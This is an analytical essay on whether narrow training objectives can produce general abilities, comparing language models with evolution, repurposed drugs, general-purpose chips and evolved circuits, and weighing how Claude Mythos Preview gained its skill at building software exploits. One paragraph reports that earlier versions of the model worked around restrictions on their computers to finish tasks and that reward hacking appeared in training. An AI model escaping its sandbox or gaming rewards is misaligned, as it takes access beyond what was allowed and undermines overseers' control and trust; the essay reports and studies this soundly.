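| How learning works | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What learning builds | A world model and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a world model too |
| How the parts carry it out | Obscure patterns of activity in neurons | Obscure patterns of numbers |

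A child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But someone doing a sum is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about predicting anything or having descendants. Alexander thinks that a model answering a mathematics question is likewise not thinking about which tokens tend to occur near each other.

Alexander supports this with research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. Claude could use a separate internal feature for each count, but a line of 100 characters would need 100 features. It could use one feature that grows with the count, but networks can't control a single value that finely. On his rough account, Claude uses a compromise: it places the counts along a spiral in six dimensions,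 and compares quantities by rotating such spirals. Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, and training on it produced a strange way of measuring length.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers the mechanism from the objective. It is weaker as evidence of wide ability, because measuring a line is a modest skill and the star-and-moon network also had a mechanism that its objective didn't specify, but a bad one. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people choose what to look at and can pick things up or ask questions, whereas a network in pre-training processes whatever text comes next. Nolfi considers this probably the most striking difference between the two, and thinks how much it limits what a model can learn is an open question.

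Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the more general mistake the *redescription fallacy*. It is the mistake of arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because its workings can be described in less impressive terms, such as statistical calculation or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. Such an argument is valid only with evidence that a system fitting the description is inherently incapable of having the capacity.

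The fallacy is reason enough to reject the slogan "it only predicts the next word", but not premise 3, which is a generalisation about what training produces and for which Chollet and Geirhos offered evidence. Millière and Buckner add that a model's architecture, objective, size and training data often can't settle what it can do, and that we have to examine the trained model. That advice applies equally to the professor example, which also infers the ability from the training task without looking at a model.

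Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, show how little it explains to call a model a next token predictor. They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, but the baseball model can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and is not much good on how to whisk an egg. To explain that difference, we have to mention what each model has learned about how words relate to each other. They add that if we reduce the models to token prediction, it is unclear why we should stop there and not call them number crunchers.

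The example also partly supports the sceptic, because the baseball model is narrow. The two models share an objective and differ in their training text, so the range of that text accounts for much of the difference in their abilities. Next-token prediction is therefore not the cause of narrowness, nor is it enough on its own to produce wide ability.

### From reproduction to mathematics

Humans are the most familiar counterexample to premise 3. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and proving theorems has never done much to increase their number. Yet selection produced brains that can do number theory. Presumably it favoured abilities such as planning, learning from others and using language because they helped our ancestors survive and raise children, and people later applied those abilities to mathematics. If so, a process with one simple criterion led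 to abilities far outside it, and the strong version of premise 3, which allows no exceptions, is false.

A sceptic could argue that reproduction, the criterion evolution selects for, is a broad task because it requires so much, but would then have trouble calling text prediction narrow. Animals have to find food, escape predators and attract mates in surroundings that keep changing, and Chollet holds that evolution optimised for adaptability itself. Predicting the text of the internet also involves many different problems.

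Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that the resemblance between learning and evolution is more than superficial. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a learner tries responses at random, and each success makes that response more likely in future. The same model describes natural selection if we read the probability of each response as the share of a population that produces it, and success as reproduction. The formal match is closer for the later, reward-based stages of training than for pre-training, which doesn't involve trying out responses like this.

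Alexander admits that the popular version of the analogy is "slightly off" because it compares evolution, the outermost process in the human case, with next-token prediction, which is one level further in. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, turns this mismatch into a serious objection. He is arguing against the *sharp left turn*, the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. His objection affects any argument that treats human evolution as a model of AI training, though he isn't defending premise 3.

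Pope argues that evolution made slight changes to a learning process rather than training minds directly, as engineers train a network. Each animal learned over its lifetime, and nearly everything it had learned was lost when it died. Culture allowed humans to pass some of it on. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He attributes the breadth of human ability to this growing stock of "training data", which includes science, rather than to a small, late change in the brain.

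On this account, selection for reproduction produced only creatures that could learn mathematics once other people had invented it and were willing to teach it. Humans lived for tens of thousands of years without algebra, and children today still have to learn it at school. This is a real weakness in the simple analogy, but it doesn't rescue premise 3. A brain capable of learning algebra is still a remarkable result of selection for reproduction, and no amount of schooling will teach algebra to a chimpanzee. Pope's explanation also gives some reason to expect breadth from language models. If breadth comes from access to what earlier generations worked out, a network trained on a large part of the written record has that access from the start.

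The better comparison is then between pre-training and what a person learns in a lifetime, as in Alexander's table. That comparison is also flawed because a child begins with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network begins with random weights. Steven Byrnes pointed out another difference in a comment on Pope's essay. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. The language models of 2023 couldn't permanently improve themselves like this. Others in the discussion replied that a system can learn from its own attempts wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in mathematics. Companies have since made heavy use of training with checkable answers.

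Pope argues that human abilities grew so quickly for a reason that is absent from AI development, and concludes that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI altogether. He compares the case to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn nothing. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes his explanation of the rapid growth and calls part of his evolutionary history misleading. His conclusion is also too sweeping for the question of narrow tasks. If billions of years of selection had produced only creatures that could do little besides feed and breed, sceptics would reasonably have cited that in support of premise 3, so the opposite result must count at least a little against it.

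It is hard to say how much the human example counts, because it is the only one we have. Biologists have described well over a million species, all of them products of selection for reproduction, and exactly one does mathematics. If we treat this as a success rate, it is what the weak version of premise 3 would lead us to expect. Worse, we were bound to observe a success. If selection produced mathematicians on only one planet in a billion, everyone discussing the question would live on that planet. From their own existence, they could infer that selection can produce mathematicians, but almost nothing about how likely it is to do so.

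Defenders of the analogy can reply that showing generality is possible is enough to refute the strong version of the argument. They can also look for cases that don't depend on our being here to notice them. Crows and octopuses solve unfamiliar problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before apes existed, which suggests that flexible intelligence isn't a fluke of one lineage. Nolfi's foraging robots and the robotic hand also developed skills that weren't rewarded, though neither became general. Language models are the most useful cases because engineers have trained many of them, so researchers can count how many stayed narrow.

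## The case that the ability was trained for after all

A third group denies that the training task is narrow, which the sceptic and the opponent both assume when they disagree about what it can produce. In this group's view, companies train language models on an extremely wide task, then give them practice in many particular skills, and openly hope that the result will be general. If so, there is no mismatch between design and ability for premise 3 to rule out, and the comparison with ordinary products such as forks also fails, because their makers don't hope for general ability.

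### A wide task under a narrow name

The baseball and baking models had the same training objective but were trained on very different text, so a fair description of each model's task has to include the text. A leading chatbot's training text covers almost everything people write about.

Broad text also contains many passages that serve as exercises in particular skills, though nobody wrote them for that purpose. A bilingual website may put an English sentence next to its French version, so predicting the French is an exercise in translation (GPT-2 learned a little French translation from such text). Similarly, a long report followed by its abstract is an exercise in summarising, and a programmer's comment followed by the code is an exercise in programming. Such passages may be rare, but the collections are huge. If only one token in a million belonged to worked examples of some skill, ten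 trillion tokens would still include ten million such tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels.

In the later stages of training, developers add skills on purpose. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of this model's training, which suggests that developers normally choose which fields a model practices in.

Some companies also state a general aim. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to trying to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence". Extrapolating text is a poor description of what these companies want from their current products, even if Pinker could describe GPT-3 as designed to do that.

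This defeats the sceptic's argument as people usually apply it to chatbots, because either premise 1 names the wrong task or premise 2 wrongly calls the task narrow. It doesn't show that chatbots are generally capable, because a system's purpose, whether narrow or general, doesn't determine how general its abilities are. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program they intended to be general. It solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but never got far beyond them.

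### Abilities that training rewards by accident

Opponents of the third position reply that its supporters confuse what training rewards with what anyone was trying to produce. A large collection of web pages includes records of chess games, which a model predicts better if it has learned the rules. But the engineers who collected the pages probably weren't trying to make a chess player, and may not have known the games were there. The ability would be unintended, and quite possibly unforeseen, even though training rewarded it from the start.

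The third position can also become untestable. If predicting text includes every skill that any text might require, then nothing a language model does could count as a surplus capability. Stafford Beer's slogan about the purpose of a system has the same fault. To make a testable claim, defenders need to name the abilities that the task covers before anyone sees what the model can do.

A general aim raises a similar problem. A company that wants general AI wants, in a loose sense, every ability. But that goal is too vague for an engineer to work on, and the company may not welcome every ability. Anthropic held one model back from general release largely because of a skill the model turned out to have, and people still disagree about whether the company trained it in that skill.

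### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and building *exploits*, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Writing for the company in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stated: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at repairing flaws.

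Some outside commentators, who have no inside information, suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on security tasks. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because there is plenty of free software to practise on, and checking whether an exploit works is much easier than building one. Anthropic already had most of what it needed, because it trained its models to program and regularly tested their security skills. The commentators also argue that when one skill suddenly improves much more than the others, the usual cause is targeted practice.

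The word "explicitly" means that the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Carlini and colleagues denied only that anyone had set out to teach the model this skill. They didn't rule out that the training text included material on security, and it would be surprising if text from the public internet included none. They also didn't rule out that the model had practised related work, such as correcting faulty programs.

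If Anthropic is right, Mythos Preview should have improved in many fields at once, whereas the commentators' view implies that its gains in security should stand out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in many fields. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests both models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws for which a model has to build exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 within the time limit, and Mythos Preview on 157.

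Raw percentages make these tests hard to compare, because a model that already scores 91 per cent can't gain 20 points. Odds give a fairer comparison. A score of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and a score of 90 per cent means 9 to 1, so rising from 80 to 90 per cent multiplies the odds by 2.25.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical olympiad proofs (USAMO 2026) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |
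| Building exploits (ExploitGym) | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
| Following links through a very long input (GraphWalks) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 6.3 |
| Reasoning about scientific charts (CharXiv) | 61.5% | 86.1% | 3.9 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| Locating known security flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
| Very hard exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 40.0% | 56.8% | 2.0 |
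| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 1.5 |

The model improved on every test, not only in security, and its biggest gain was in mathematics. That result deserves some caution, because the olympiad has only six problems and two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models. But the third judge, from Google, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions. The contest also took place after Anthropic had finished collecting the training data, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

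Wide gains are weaker evidence for Anthropic's account than they seem, because targeted practice in a dozen fields will also produce gains in a dozen fields. Developers make heavy use of rewards that a computer can check in mathematics and programming in particular. The commentators' account also fits wide gains, since it holds that a larger model is somewhat better at everything and improves more wherever Anthropic supplied practice. It is hard to see how scores could refute that account, unless they showed that security had improved no more than anything else.

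It is more useful to ask whether Mythos Preview was further ahead of trend in security than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic has its own index of general ability, on which its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic later placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead.

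Five months is well inside Epoch AI's interval, so these figures give little reason to think that the gain in security skills needed a special cause. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic tracked only its own models, mostly on unpublished tests. It also warns that the error bars for Mythos Preview are large. Anthropic attributes the general gain to advances by its human researchers, and has given outside reviewers details that it won't publish.

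A general improvement can also look like a sudden leap in a single skill. Suppose that building an exploit takes 20 steps, and that one mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will succeed in about 1 attempt in 87. If better reasoning raises that rate to 92 per cent, it will succeed in about 1 attempt in 5. These numbers are invented, and a real model can notice a mistake and try again, but a modest improvement in reliability could similarly turn near-total failure into frequent success. The same improvement would make much less difference to a task with only two or three steps.

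This would help to explain Epoch AI's conclusion that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clear advance was in exploiting them. Serious flaws on record at 21 organisations did rise to 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline in May 2026, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so the companies may have searched harder. When the model examined curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An advance mainly in exploiting flaws doesn't rule out targeted training, since a company could have rewarded only finished exploits.

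A third possible explanation, besides targeted training and general improvement, is that the model practised the skill without anyone intending it to. Anthropic reports that, to finish a task, earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes worked around restrictions on the computers they were using. Its monitoring also found loosely similar *reward hacking* during training, which means earning the reward in a way the engineers didn't intend. Even if a model broke out of its restrictions in only one training episode in 10,000, a run of 100 million episodes would contain 10,000 cases, and training would have reinforced those that earned a reward. Training computers have a small, repetitive set of restrictions, so this practice is unlikely to account for most of the skill.

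### What Anthropic said about later models

Anthropic's later statements describe its training more precisely than "did not explicitly train". When it announced Claude Opus 4.7, a week after Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that during training it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's security skills. In June, it wrote that any such skill in Claude Sonnet 5 probably came from the model's general capabilities. In July, it said it had intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Claude Opus 5, on security tasks.

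The comparison between those two models is the closest thing to an experiment in this dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a test in which each model had 250 attempts to exploit flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8 built a full exploit in 22 of its attempts, and Opus 5 in 131. On another test, ExploitBench, the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, general improvement was enough to take the models from rarely building working exploits to often building them. That would make a sudden leap poor evidence of targeted practice, and so remove one of the main reasons for suspecting it in Mythos Preview.

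The comparison with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is less favourable to Anthropic's account. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability. When Anthropic asked both models to find and exploit flaws in widely used free software, they did about equally well at finding flaws, scoring on 79.4 and 80 per cent of the targets. But Opus 5 built only 4 complete exploits, while Mythos 5 built 13. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of the 250 attempts.

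If skill at exploits depended only on general ability, two models with similar general ability should be about equally good at them. If Mythos 5 had security training that Opus 5 lacked, that would explain the gap between them, but so would other differences. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable there as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

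On this evidence, general training can produce much of the skill, and Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is the more likely one. That conclusion depends heavily on Anthropic's word, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since a company looks less responsible for a dangerous skill that emerged than for one it taught. But a false statement would be risky, because many employees would know it was false. Even if some targeted practice improved the skill, general training could have produced most of it.

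If Anthropic is right, it didn't aim for this skill, but the skill was partly foreseen. The AI Security Institute had tested models for security skills since 2023 and had watched them improve rapidly, so a better model could be expected to be better at this. The size of the jump was harder to predict. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

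### How an outsider could tell

A detailed description of the training would be the most direct evidence. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview on a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". That description is compatible with almost any account of how the model acquired its security skill. A list of the kinds of task used in reinforcement learning, with the number of episodes for each, would be far more informative, and Anthropic could provide it without publishing the tasks themselves.

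Companies can also search their own training data. To check one of its tests, Anthropic searched its pre-training text and found most of the test's questions and their answers. An independent auditor could ask for a similar search for security exercises. That search would miss any practice the model got by breaking rules during training, which would show up only in records of what the model did.

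A stronger method is to remove the relevant data, retrain the model and see whether the ability survives. This shows whether the data was necessary for the ability, but not whether anyone included it for that purpose. Removing the chess records would presumably make a model worse at chess even if no one had intended it to play. To find out what the developers intended, we would need their plans and instructions.

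The result also depends on how much training material the researchers remove. They could remove exercises in building exploits, everything about computer security, or every example of someone correcting a faulty program. An ability that survives only the first removal depends on closely related material, while one that survives all three comes from something much more general. Retraining a leading model several times would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably have to use smaller models, which may not have the ability. Opus 5 is a partial substitute for this experiment, but Anthropic never trained an otherwise identical model with security tasks included.

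Comparing saved versions of a model, known as *checkpoints*, is much cheaper. Testers can measure a skill after pre-training and again after each later stage. Anthropic's account would be much stronger if exploit building jumped during a stage that consisted only of ordinary programming. If the jump came when security tasks were introduced, that would support the commentators' account. Epoch AI's analysis includes a rough comparison of this kind. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview had security scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the April 2026 version scored much higher. Anthropic hasn't published what caused the improvement.

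Comparing checkpoints can be misleading because a model may already have most of an ability after pre-training but be unable to use it, for example if it stops after a few steps. Later training that teaches it to keep working would then seem to create the ability, when it had only made the ability usable. Testers can check for this by giving the earlier checkpoint a few worked examples or a small amount of fine-tuning. If its score rises steeply, most of the ability was probably there already.

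Registering predictions in advance would also help prevent people from choosing their evidence after seeing the result. Before a company trains a new model, forecasters could use earlier models to work out how exploit scores rise with general ability, and publish the rule. They could then apply the rule to the new model's general score, and an exploit score far above the prediction would suggest a special cause. Epoch AI had to choose its tests afterwards, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two of the tests that contributed most to the jump, came out only after Mythos Preview. Registered predictions are also the best way to establish that an ability was unforeseen, since people often feel in hindsight that they expected a result.

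How an ability arose also affects how strongly it counts as evidence of generality. In the invented example from the first section, passing a varied test raised the odds that a system was generally capable from 1:199 to about 1:2. If engineers had instead kept training the system on similar tasks until it passed, a general system might pass 99 per cent of the time and a narrow one 90 per cent. Passing would then multiply the odds by only 1.1, to about 1:181. The system could be just as good at the test, but the result would barely help to distinguish a general system from a narrow one. A milder form of this problem arises when a company trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, because part of that score is luck.

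New questions of the same kind only partly solve this. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public puzzles of Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, then reported its score on a set that isn't public. A good score shows that the model didn't just memorise answers, but it had still practised that type of puzzle. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic rewrote 100 questions about scientific charts so that the correct answers changed, and the model did better on the new versions than on the originals. Undiscovered flaws are an even better safeguard against memorised answers, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but a model with long practice on other flaws could find them too.

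A test of generality must use kinds of tasks that the developers did not use to train the system or to choose between versions of it. By that standard, the exploits that Opus 5 built are better evidence of breadth than those that Mythos Preview built, because Anthropic has said explicitly that it kept such tasks out of Opus 5's training.

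## Whether ordinary products are a fair comparison

The usual reply to the design-goal argument is that ordinary products often do more than their makers intended, so trained systems can too. This inference is sound only if the products gained their extra uses for a reason that also applies to neural networks, and the reason varies from case to case. People sometimes find a new use for a finished product, such as a drug. Engineers sometimes solve a narrow problem with a general-purpose part, such as a programmable chip. A blind search that keeps whatever scores well sometimes produces an ability that nobody asked for.

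### New uses for finished products

In 1989 Pfizer researchers were looking for a drug to treat angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. As *The Potential Role of Sildenafil in Cancer Management through EPR Augmentation* recounts, the compound they tested, sildenafil, had only weak effects on the circulation and no advantage over the nitrates doctors already prescribed. But healthy volunteers who took repeated doses began to report erections.

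*Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors* explains why Pfizer took this side effect seriously. In 1990, researchers identified nitric oxide as a key chemical signal in erections. Nitric oxide raises the level of cGMP, a molecule that relaxes the muscle in the penis and lets blood flow in. Sildenafil strengthens the signal by blocking an enzyme that breaks cGMP down. By 1993 the drug's future as an angina treatment looked doubtful, and Pfizer developed it into Viagra.

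Nobody sought or foresaw sildenafil's new use, but the drug had not gained a new ability. It relaxes the walls of blood vessels, which turned out to matter more in one organ than in another. Its later use against high blood pressure in the lungs relies on the same effect. *Drug Repurposing Approaches for the Treatment of Influenza Viral Infection* points out that sildenafil never reached the market for its original purpose, so it wasn't quite a finished product either.

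One famous drug doesn't show how often this happens. In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) tried to measure how often exaptation occurred among 83 drugs with new active ingredients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1998 and 2000. They used a commercial database to list the use each drug was first sold for and every effective use that appeared afterwards, up to 2013.

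They then had to decide which of the later uses were different enough to count. A drug for one kind of infection that also works on a similar infection has not changed its function much. Their first method used a standard classification of diseases, a tree with 17 main branches. Parkinson's disease and depression are on different main branches, so using the Parkinson's drug tolcapone for depression counted as a large change. But the tree can mislead, because a painkiller for cancer patients may be listed under cancer, as if it attacked the tumour. So two people also examined how each drug works and judged every use separately. They rejected 62 uses that the tree had classed as exaptations, and the study's main results rely on their stricter judgments.

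The 83 drugs gained 430 later uses, or about five each, and 179 of those uses (42 per cent) were exaptations. More than half of the drugs, 46 of the 83, had no exaptations, while thalidomide had 45, the most of any drug. Without thalidomide, the average falls from 2.2 exaptations per drug to 1.6.

Thalidomide first went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative, and its makers withdrew it after it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964 a doctor named Sheskin gave it to a patient with an agonising complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate him, and the complication disappeared. Doctors later found that thalidomide also worked against several conditions associated with AIDS and against multiple myeloma, a cancer. Unlike sildenafil's uses, many of thalidomide's depend on different biological mechanisms. Researchers have found at least seven of these mechanisms, all of them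 unanticipated.

Andriani and colleagues count an exaptation only when people adopt the new use. In their example, a designer who merely imagines throwing a cake pan as a toy has not produced one, but a shop that sells cake pans as flying discs has. This rule makes exaptations easier to count, but the study therefore measures what people did with the drugs as well as what the drugs could do. By the same rule, the study would not count sildenafil's famous change of purpose, because the drug, which the FDA approved in 1998, was already a treatment for erectile dysfunction when it went on sale.

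### General parts in narrow products

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel to make a set of specialised chips for its printing calculators. Intel's engineers thought the design was too complicated and suggested a small general-purpose processor instead. It would read its instructions from a memory chip, so the calculator's functions could be written as a program instead of built into the circuits. Intel negotiated the right to sell the resulting chip, the 4004, to other customers and put it on the market in 1971. Engineers could then use the same chip in other machines by writing a different program.

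Busicom only wanted calculators, but the cheapest good solution was a general-purpose chip. Intel's engineers knew this when they chose it, so the chip's versatility was neither an accident nor a surprise to them.

Graphics chips became general more gradually. A video game has to work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and the calculations are similar from one pixel to the next. Manufacturers therefore built chips that do many similar calculations at once. In the early 2000s they made these chips more programmable so that games could have better lighting and textures. Scientists then found that they could run other calculations on the same hardware by writing them as graphics tasks. Nvidia released tools in 2007 that made this workaround unnecessary, and in 2012 researchers used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network whose success at recognising images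 started the modern boom in neural networks. By then Nvidia was designing for general computing, so it was no longer an unplanned use.

Some sets of rules are general even though nobody needed them to be. The standard for generality is *Turing completeness*. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a long tape of cells, each holding a symbol. A head reads one cell, writes a new symbol there and moves one cell left or right, following a fixed table of rules. Some of these simple machines can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and tape. A system is Turing-complete if someone can set it up to do the same.

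Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, proved this for a card game about magical combat. Their construction works as follows:

- **The tape** is a row of creatures. Each creature's type represents a symbol, so an Aetherborn is symbol 1 and a Sliver is symbol 18. Its strength represents its distance from the head, and its colour shows which side of the head it is on.
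- **Reading** takes place when a player casts a spell that weakens every creature by two points. Only the creature under the head is weak enough to die.
- **The rules** are cards that create a new creature whenever a creature of a certain type dies. Other cards in the game can change the wording of these cards. One altered card, for example, now creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which means "replace symbol 1 with symbol 18 and move left".
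- **Moving** the head takes further spells, which strengthen the creatures on one side and weaken those on the other so that the distances stay correct.

The machine has 18 symbols and two internal states, so it needs 36 of these altered cards. Once the cards are in place, neither player has any choices left, and the first player wins if and only if the calculation eventually stops. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given calculation will stop, so no general method can determine who will win any given game of this kind.

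Others have found the same property in the computer game *Civilization*, and *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) finds it in another trading card game. Churchill and colleagues set aside games such as *Minecraft*, whose designers deliberately let players build large simulations. Magic is a better example of an unintended ability because its designers wanted a game about fighting wizards. But the cards do nothing useful until someone arranges them, and each step of the calculation takes each player three or four turns.

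### By-products of a blind search

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits whose wiring no engineer chose. Layzell connected ten transistors through a grid of switches that a computer could open and close. A program tried different switch settings, scored each circuit, and made new settings by combining and slightly altering the best ones. The aim was to produce an *oscillator*, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second.

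The score for each circuit was

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest frequencies during the test, and *k* a constant. The second part is largest when the frequency is steady and exactly on target. If the frequency was 60 cycles a second or less, the circuit scored only *a*. Layzell included *a* because oscillation hardly ever arises by chance in a random network of transistors. Rewarding any strong output, even noise, gave the search something to improve at the start.

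Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without being the stable oscillators Layzell had asked for. They worked as radio receivers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score.

Nobody aimed for or foresaw the radio, but it raised the circuits' score. It was also a shortcut, because it depended on the computers in that laboratory. The circuits received radio signals instead of oscillating properly, so they had swapped the intended ability for another. The experiment is good evidence that a search can produce things its designer never thought of, but poor evidence that it produces things with broad abilities.

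Even the successful oscillators were fragile. Some stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones could change the frequency by 30 per cent. Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms that live in unchanging surroundings and become efficient specialists. They write that general solutions occur only in organisms whose surroundings vary greatly.

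In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) studied metabolic networks, the sets of chemical reactions with which cells turn food into the molecules they need. They asked whether a network that lets a cell live on one required food usually lets it live on others too, and they found such extra abilities.

They began with the network of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which has 1,397 reactions. Their program added a random reaction from a list of about 5,900 known ones, then removed another at random. After each removal, it calculated whether the network could still make all 63 essential molecules with glucose as its only source of carbon and energy. If it couldn't, the program put the reaction back and tried removing a different one. After 5,000 such swaps, the network resembled that of *E. coli* no more than chance would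 predict, and the program saved a copy. It repeated this until it had 500 networks. All of them could live on glucose, and the program hadn't required them to live on anything else.

Barve and Wagner then tested each network on 49 other foods. Of the networks, 96 per cent could live on at least one of these foods, and the average was 4.86. They write in the summary that viability on glucose may bring viability on "up to 44" other foods, but that figure counts every food that at least one of the 500 networks could use. The results also varied with the required food, from an average of 9.75 other foods for networks that had to live on acetate to only 0.1 for those that had to live on deoxyadenosine, a building block of DNA.

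Networks could live on extra foods because a cell turns glucose into other molecules step by step, and if it can also take in one of those molecules, it can start from there. Of the glucose networks, 77 per cent could live on glucose-6-phosphate, which is one reaction away from glucose. The others couldn't, because they broke glucose down by a different route. Extra foods were often chemically similar to the required one, so networks that could live on one sugar could often live on others.

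Networks with more reactions could use more extra foods. Barve and Wagner also required networks to live on two foods. In 77 per cent of the pairs they tried, these networks could use more extra foods than the combined total for each food alone. The effect was larger when the two foods were chemically dissimilar.

These networks existed only in a computer, and Barve and Wagner assumed that cells could absorb all 50 foods. But when researchers evolved living *Pseudomonas putida* bacteria to grow better on the sugar xylose, the new strains could also use another sugar, arabinose, just as efficiently, though their ancestors couldn't use it at all. Outside scientists told Quanta Magazine (2013) that Barve and Wagner's study was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in metabolism.

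The procedure was also simpler than evolution or training. It sampled at random from all the networks that passed the test, without favouring those that grew faster. Barve and Wagner were therefore addressing a slightly different question, which is what else a network can probably do if all we know is that it can do one job. They also checked whether favouring fast growth would change the answer, and found that fast-growing networks could use even more extra foods.

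### Which similarities matter

An argument from analogy takes two things that are alike in some ways and concludes that they are probably alike in another. Counting the similarities is a poor way to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer, so it was less like Antarctica than Mars is today. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy gives a better reason to expect life on ancient Mars.

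The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good scientific analogy must meet three conditions. The two things must have observable similarities. In the familiar case, these similarities must be causally connected to the feature the argument is about. And the new case must not lack anything essential to that connection. Scientists once compared heat to a flowing fluid, for example, but the comparison fails by Hesse's standard because heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

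According to the encyclopedia, these conditions are useful but too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without observable similarities or causes, and which differences are essential depends on the conclusion. Paul Bartha's later account loosens the conditions but keeps the central idea. He requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the further feature. He also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

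The simplest form of the product analogy fails Bartha's first test. Sildenafil's makers developed it for one purpose and it had another use, so, by this analogy, a language model trained for one purpose will have other uses too. The known similarity is the narrow purpose, but that is not what gave sildenafil its second use. To repair the analogy, we have to identify what did produce the extra uses and ask whether trained networks have it.

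Drugs turned out to have new uses because a drug's chemical effect mattered in more than one part of the body and many people tried the drug in new circumstances. Language models also have many users, but a model has no single effect that users could apply in new places, and the dispute is about whether its abilities carry over.

The 4004 could be used beyond its original purpose because it was programmable. If a language model can follow any instruction, it has something similar. But nobody deliberately built this ability into the model, so a sceptic who doubts that training can produce it won't accept it as a premise, and the analogy would be circular.

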